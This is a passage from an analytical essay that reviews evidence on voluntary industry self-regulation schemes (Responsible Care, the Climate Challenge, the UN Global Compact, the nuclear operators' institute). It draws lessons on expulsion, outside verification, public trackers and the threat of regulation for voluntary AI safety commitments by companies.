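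Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no sign that membership had reduced pollution after they accounted for differences between members and non-members. A simple comparison of the two groups would have been misleading. In an early draft of their study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they report that air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity, fell by 11.8% a year among members and 2.6% among non-members.

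To deal with self-selection, King and Lenox took the companies that joined or left during the period and compared each one's improvement as a member with its improvement as a non-member. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between companies. Companies improved 0.070 a year more slowly as members, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.15 slower to 0.01 faster. The estimate is imprecise because few companies changed status. It doesn't establish that the programme did harm, but any benefit was probably small.

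In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins the programme but shouldn't affect a plant's pollution in any other way. Their draft of the paper gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local political pressure at a plant in New Jersey leads Dow to join, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. A later change in the Louisiana plant's pollution is then more likely to be an effect of the programme.

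They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so joining would have offset nearly four years of those cuts. King and Lenox had suggested that this could happen because membership makes good and bad companies look alike, which relieves the pressure on the bad ones.

The 15.9% figure is less certain than the finding of no benefit. In the draft, which used fewer plants and a different main measure, the estimate ranged from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. The method also assumes that a company's plants don't share cleaner technology, which seems doubtful for a company like Dow.

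Responsible Care does seem to have made plants safer. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced accidents. An explosion is very expensive for the company that owns the plant, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. If that explains the difference, AI companies will find it easier to keep promises that also protect the companies, such as a promise to prevent theft of their models, than promises that mainly benefit outsiders.

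Results for other voluntary programmes also vary. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite some studies that found such programmes quite effective and others that found them useless or worse.

### Early and late joiners of the Climate Challenge

The Climate Challenge was an agreement between American electric utilities and the Department of Energy to limit greenhouse gas emissions by 2000. The Clinton administration was considering a system of tradable emissions permits, and the industry wanted to show that no law was needed. Each utility chose its own target and reported its progress every year. It faced no penalty for missing the target and could leave at any time.

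Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 utilities. Of these, 62 joined a voluntary agreement at an official ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 never joined. To account for self-selection, they estimated how likely each utility was to join early, late or not at all, based on factors such as its size, its earlier spending on pollution controls and state politics. They then tested whether these estimated likelihoods, rather than actual membership, were related to the utility's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity.

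Overall, participation in the programme made no significant difference to emissions. Utilities that were likely to join early had significantly lower emissions than non-participants, while those likely to join late did not. The late joiners had spent less on pollution controls before the programme than utilities that never joined.

The estimated benefit of joining early is too large to believe. In the paper's example, an average utility that joins early goes from emitting 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour in 1996 to 0.204 tons in 2000. This 70% cut would have required replacing most of its coal and gas generation within four years. Delmas and Montes-Sancho describe the decrease as 14.1%, which fits their example only as a yearly average over five years.

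There are also two reasons to doubt that joining early caused any reduction. First, the study compares levels of emissions, not each utility's change since before the programme, so early joiners may already have been cleaner. Second, early joiners tended to be in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws. Those states may have pushed utilities to cut emissions anyway, and the researchers controlled for only two state policies that could have done so.

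The White House AI commitments show a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues scored the first seven companies much higher than the eight that joined two months later. This gap is consistent with the idea that companies that join a scheme late do so mostly to be associated with its founders. But it doesn't show that joining late leads to weaker compliance, because most of the first seven were leading AI developers.

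### The UN Global Compact

Companies that join the UN Global Compact, which began in 2000, commit to ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. They must also report their progress every year. The Compact introduced the reporting rule in 2004 and first enforced it in January 2008, when it removed 394 companies, according to CSRwire, a corporate news service.

| Date | Companies taking part | Total removed so far |
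|---|---|---|
| February 2012 | Over 7,000 | 3,123 |
| October 2015 | – | Over 5,800 |
| August 2024 | – | 16,095 |
| December 2025 | Over 23,000 | – |
| April 2026 | – | 19,155 |

The 2012 figures come from TriplePundit's *UN Global Compact Expels Thousands of Companies* (2012), and the 2015 figure comes from Rasche's *UN Global Compact Expels More Participants than New Participants Join* (2015). The rest come from the Compact's own review of 2025 and two editions of its *Delisted Participants* list. The last two removal totals include organisations that aren't companies, and the 2026 list may also include participants removed for reasons other than failing to report.

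Growth was uneven. From January to October 2015, 1,072 companies joined and 984 were expelled. Rasche, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, blamed the low barrier to entry, since a company could join by writing a letter. He proposed requiring companies to submit a report before joining. He also thought the UN's target of 20,000 participants by 2020 was out of reach, but the number of companies nearly doubled in the five years to 2025.

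The share of companies that report is harder to establish. In the first half of 2013, 3,288 participants owed a report and 2,233 companies submitted one, or 68%, according to the UN Global Compact (2013). A year later, 3,404 participants owed a report and 2,423 companies submitted one, or 71% (UN Global Compact, 2014).

Expulsions can keep this rate high even when companies are steadily losing interest. Suppose 1,000 companies join a scheme, 100 of them stop reporting each year, and the scheme expels a company after two missed reports. In year five, 500 companies still report, which is 50% of those that joined. But the scheme has expelled 300 by then, so its official filing rate is 500 out of the remaining 700, or 71%.

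Something similar probably explains much of the Compact's improvement from 2013 to 2014. The Compact expelled 99 companies in the first half of 2013. If they had stayed on the list without reporting, the 2014 rate would have been 69%, so removing them accounts for about two of the three percentage points gained.

More recent figures are hard to reconcile. The UN Global Compact Network Switzerland counts 11,529 reports worldwide in 2025, about half the number of companies taking part at the end of that year. The filing rate among companies with a report due was higher, because a company's first report is not due until the year after it joins. In early September 2026, five weeks after that year's main deadline, the Compact listed 4,694 participants as overdue, equal to about a fifth of the companies taking part. Nearly all these numbers come from the Compact itself, which has an interest in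 looking successful, but it publishes the names of the participants it removes, so outsiders can at least check the removals.

*Which Firms Leave Multi-stakeholder Initiatives?* (2020) analysed 15,853 businesses that had joined the Compact by 2015. Small and medium-sized companies were more likely to leave than large or publicly traded ones. Companies in countries with a local network of participants were less likely to leave, as were early joiners. The result for early joiners would fit the Climate Challenge results, but a conference version of the same study, *What Firms Leave Multi-stakeholder Initiatives?*, reported the opposite from the same number of businesses. The finding evidently depends on how the researchers analysed the data.

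### Comparing the schemes

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear plant operators regulate themselves. Joseph Rees studied the institute in detail and judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave its assessment of a member to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

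| Scheme | Penalty for members | Outside checks | Who could see the laggards | Threat of regulation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, to 2001 | Expulsion, unused as of 2000 | None required | Anyone, from government emissions data | Yes | No cut in pollution compared with non-members, but fewer accidents |
| Climate Challenge | None | Department of Energy reviewed companies' own reports | Mainly the department | Yes, especially at first | No overall effect |
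| Global Compact | Expulsion, used thousands of times | None of members' conduct | Anyone, from a list of overdue reports | Little | More companies, with high turnover |
| Nuclear operators' institute | Shutdown by the regulator | Institute and regulator | The institute, and sometimes the regulator | Yes | Judged highly successful |

Four schemes can't separate four explanations, particularly when researchers measured different results for each. But the comparison does rule out some simple stories.

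### Expulsion

The Global Compact has expelled thousands of participants and still grown, so organisers needn't fear that enforcing a reporting rule will destroy their scheme. This record is weaker evidence that the threat of expulsion makes companies report. The companies that leave are mostly small, and Rasche argues that they gain little from their association with the UN, so losing it may not worry them. Expulsion also depends on whether a company reports, not on how it behaves.

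The Hiroshima questionnaire is the AI scheme closest to this model, because the OECD can remove a company from its public list. But removing a leading developer would deprive readers of one of the reports they most need, and the developer would know this. The Seoul commitments have no procedure for expelling a signatory that never published a framework, such as Mistral AI. Marking the company as overdue on an official list would probably be more useful than expelling it, since it would stay visible.

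### Outside verification

Responsible Care had no outside checks and failed to cut pollution, which is consistent with the view that verification matters, but a single failure can't show that verification would have helped. The drop in accidents shows that companies sometimes improve without verification. In the nuclear industry, inspections came with a regulator that could close a plant, so nobody can say how well the inspections would have worked alone. The nuclear industry also had few operators, as AI does, but regulation limited competition between them, while AI companies compete intensely.

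The chemical industry eventually added outside checks. In 2002, a representative of the programme responded to King and Lenox's findings by pointing to a new security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of chemical accidents, explains that every member needed independent certification from 2005. Both pollution studies end before then, so their poor results don't apply to the certified programme.

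In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King believes that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, but that effective ones also rely on campaigners or the threat of government action to discipline members. AI companies now have some third-party checking, but their embedded evaluators can only embarrass a company, not penalise it.

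### A persistent tracker

The government's emissions database tracked chemical companies unusually well, covering both members and non-members of Responsible Care every year. Researchers used it to discover that the scheme wasn't cutting pollution, but being tracked didn't make members improve faster than non-members. Public data may still have helped to reduce emissions across the whole industry. The two pollution studies can't test this, because every company they compare was in the database.

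A tracker can reward companies for making a commitment, whether or not they keep it. In 1995 the Council on Economic Priorities, a nonprofit, put the utility Virginia Power on a list of the worst polluters, partly because it hadn't joined the Climate Challenge. A utility could avoid that criticism by joining, without cutting emissions. An AI tracker that records only whether a company has a safety framework creates the same incentive.

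The Global Compact's list of overdue participants provides weak evidence that naming companies speeds up reporting. The list, *Non-Communicating Participants*, had 4,923 names on 22 August 2026 and 229 fewer by 4 September. Some of those participants presumably reported after seeing themselves listed. But they could report until the end of December, so many might have done so anyway.

Several trackers cover AI companies, though not all are kept up to date. No study has compared companies that an AI tracker covers with similar companies that it doesn't. Such a study would be difficult because the trackers cover the most important developers first.

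### The threat of regulation

Regulation has the most direct support as an explanation, though the evidence is mainly about which companies join. Political pressure in their home states and higher spending on dealing with regulators both made utilities more likely to join the Climate Challenge early. The same pressure might have led those utilities to cut emissions even without the programme.

A general threat to the industry is not enough. The Chemical Manufacturers Association had a long history of protecting its members from government intervention, and Responsible Care still didn't reduce their pollution. An industry-wide threat gives each company a reason to want the scheme to look successful, but also to let the others do the work. The nuclear regulator, by contrast, could act against a single plant.

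California and the EU can now fine individual AI companies, which makes the threat closer to that in the nuclear case. But many voluntary promises go beyond what those laws require. For those promises, companies face at most the general threat of new laws, which can fade if a scheme appears to be working. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that Climate Challenge participants had committed to reductions equal to almost half of what the United States had pledged in 1992. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that utilities joining after that may have thought the programme would succeed without their help. Governments could make a similar mistake with the White House accord if they treat six signed audit contracts as proof that AI companies don't need a law requiring audits.
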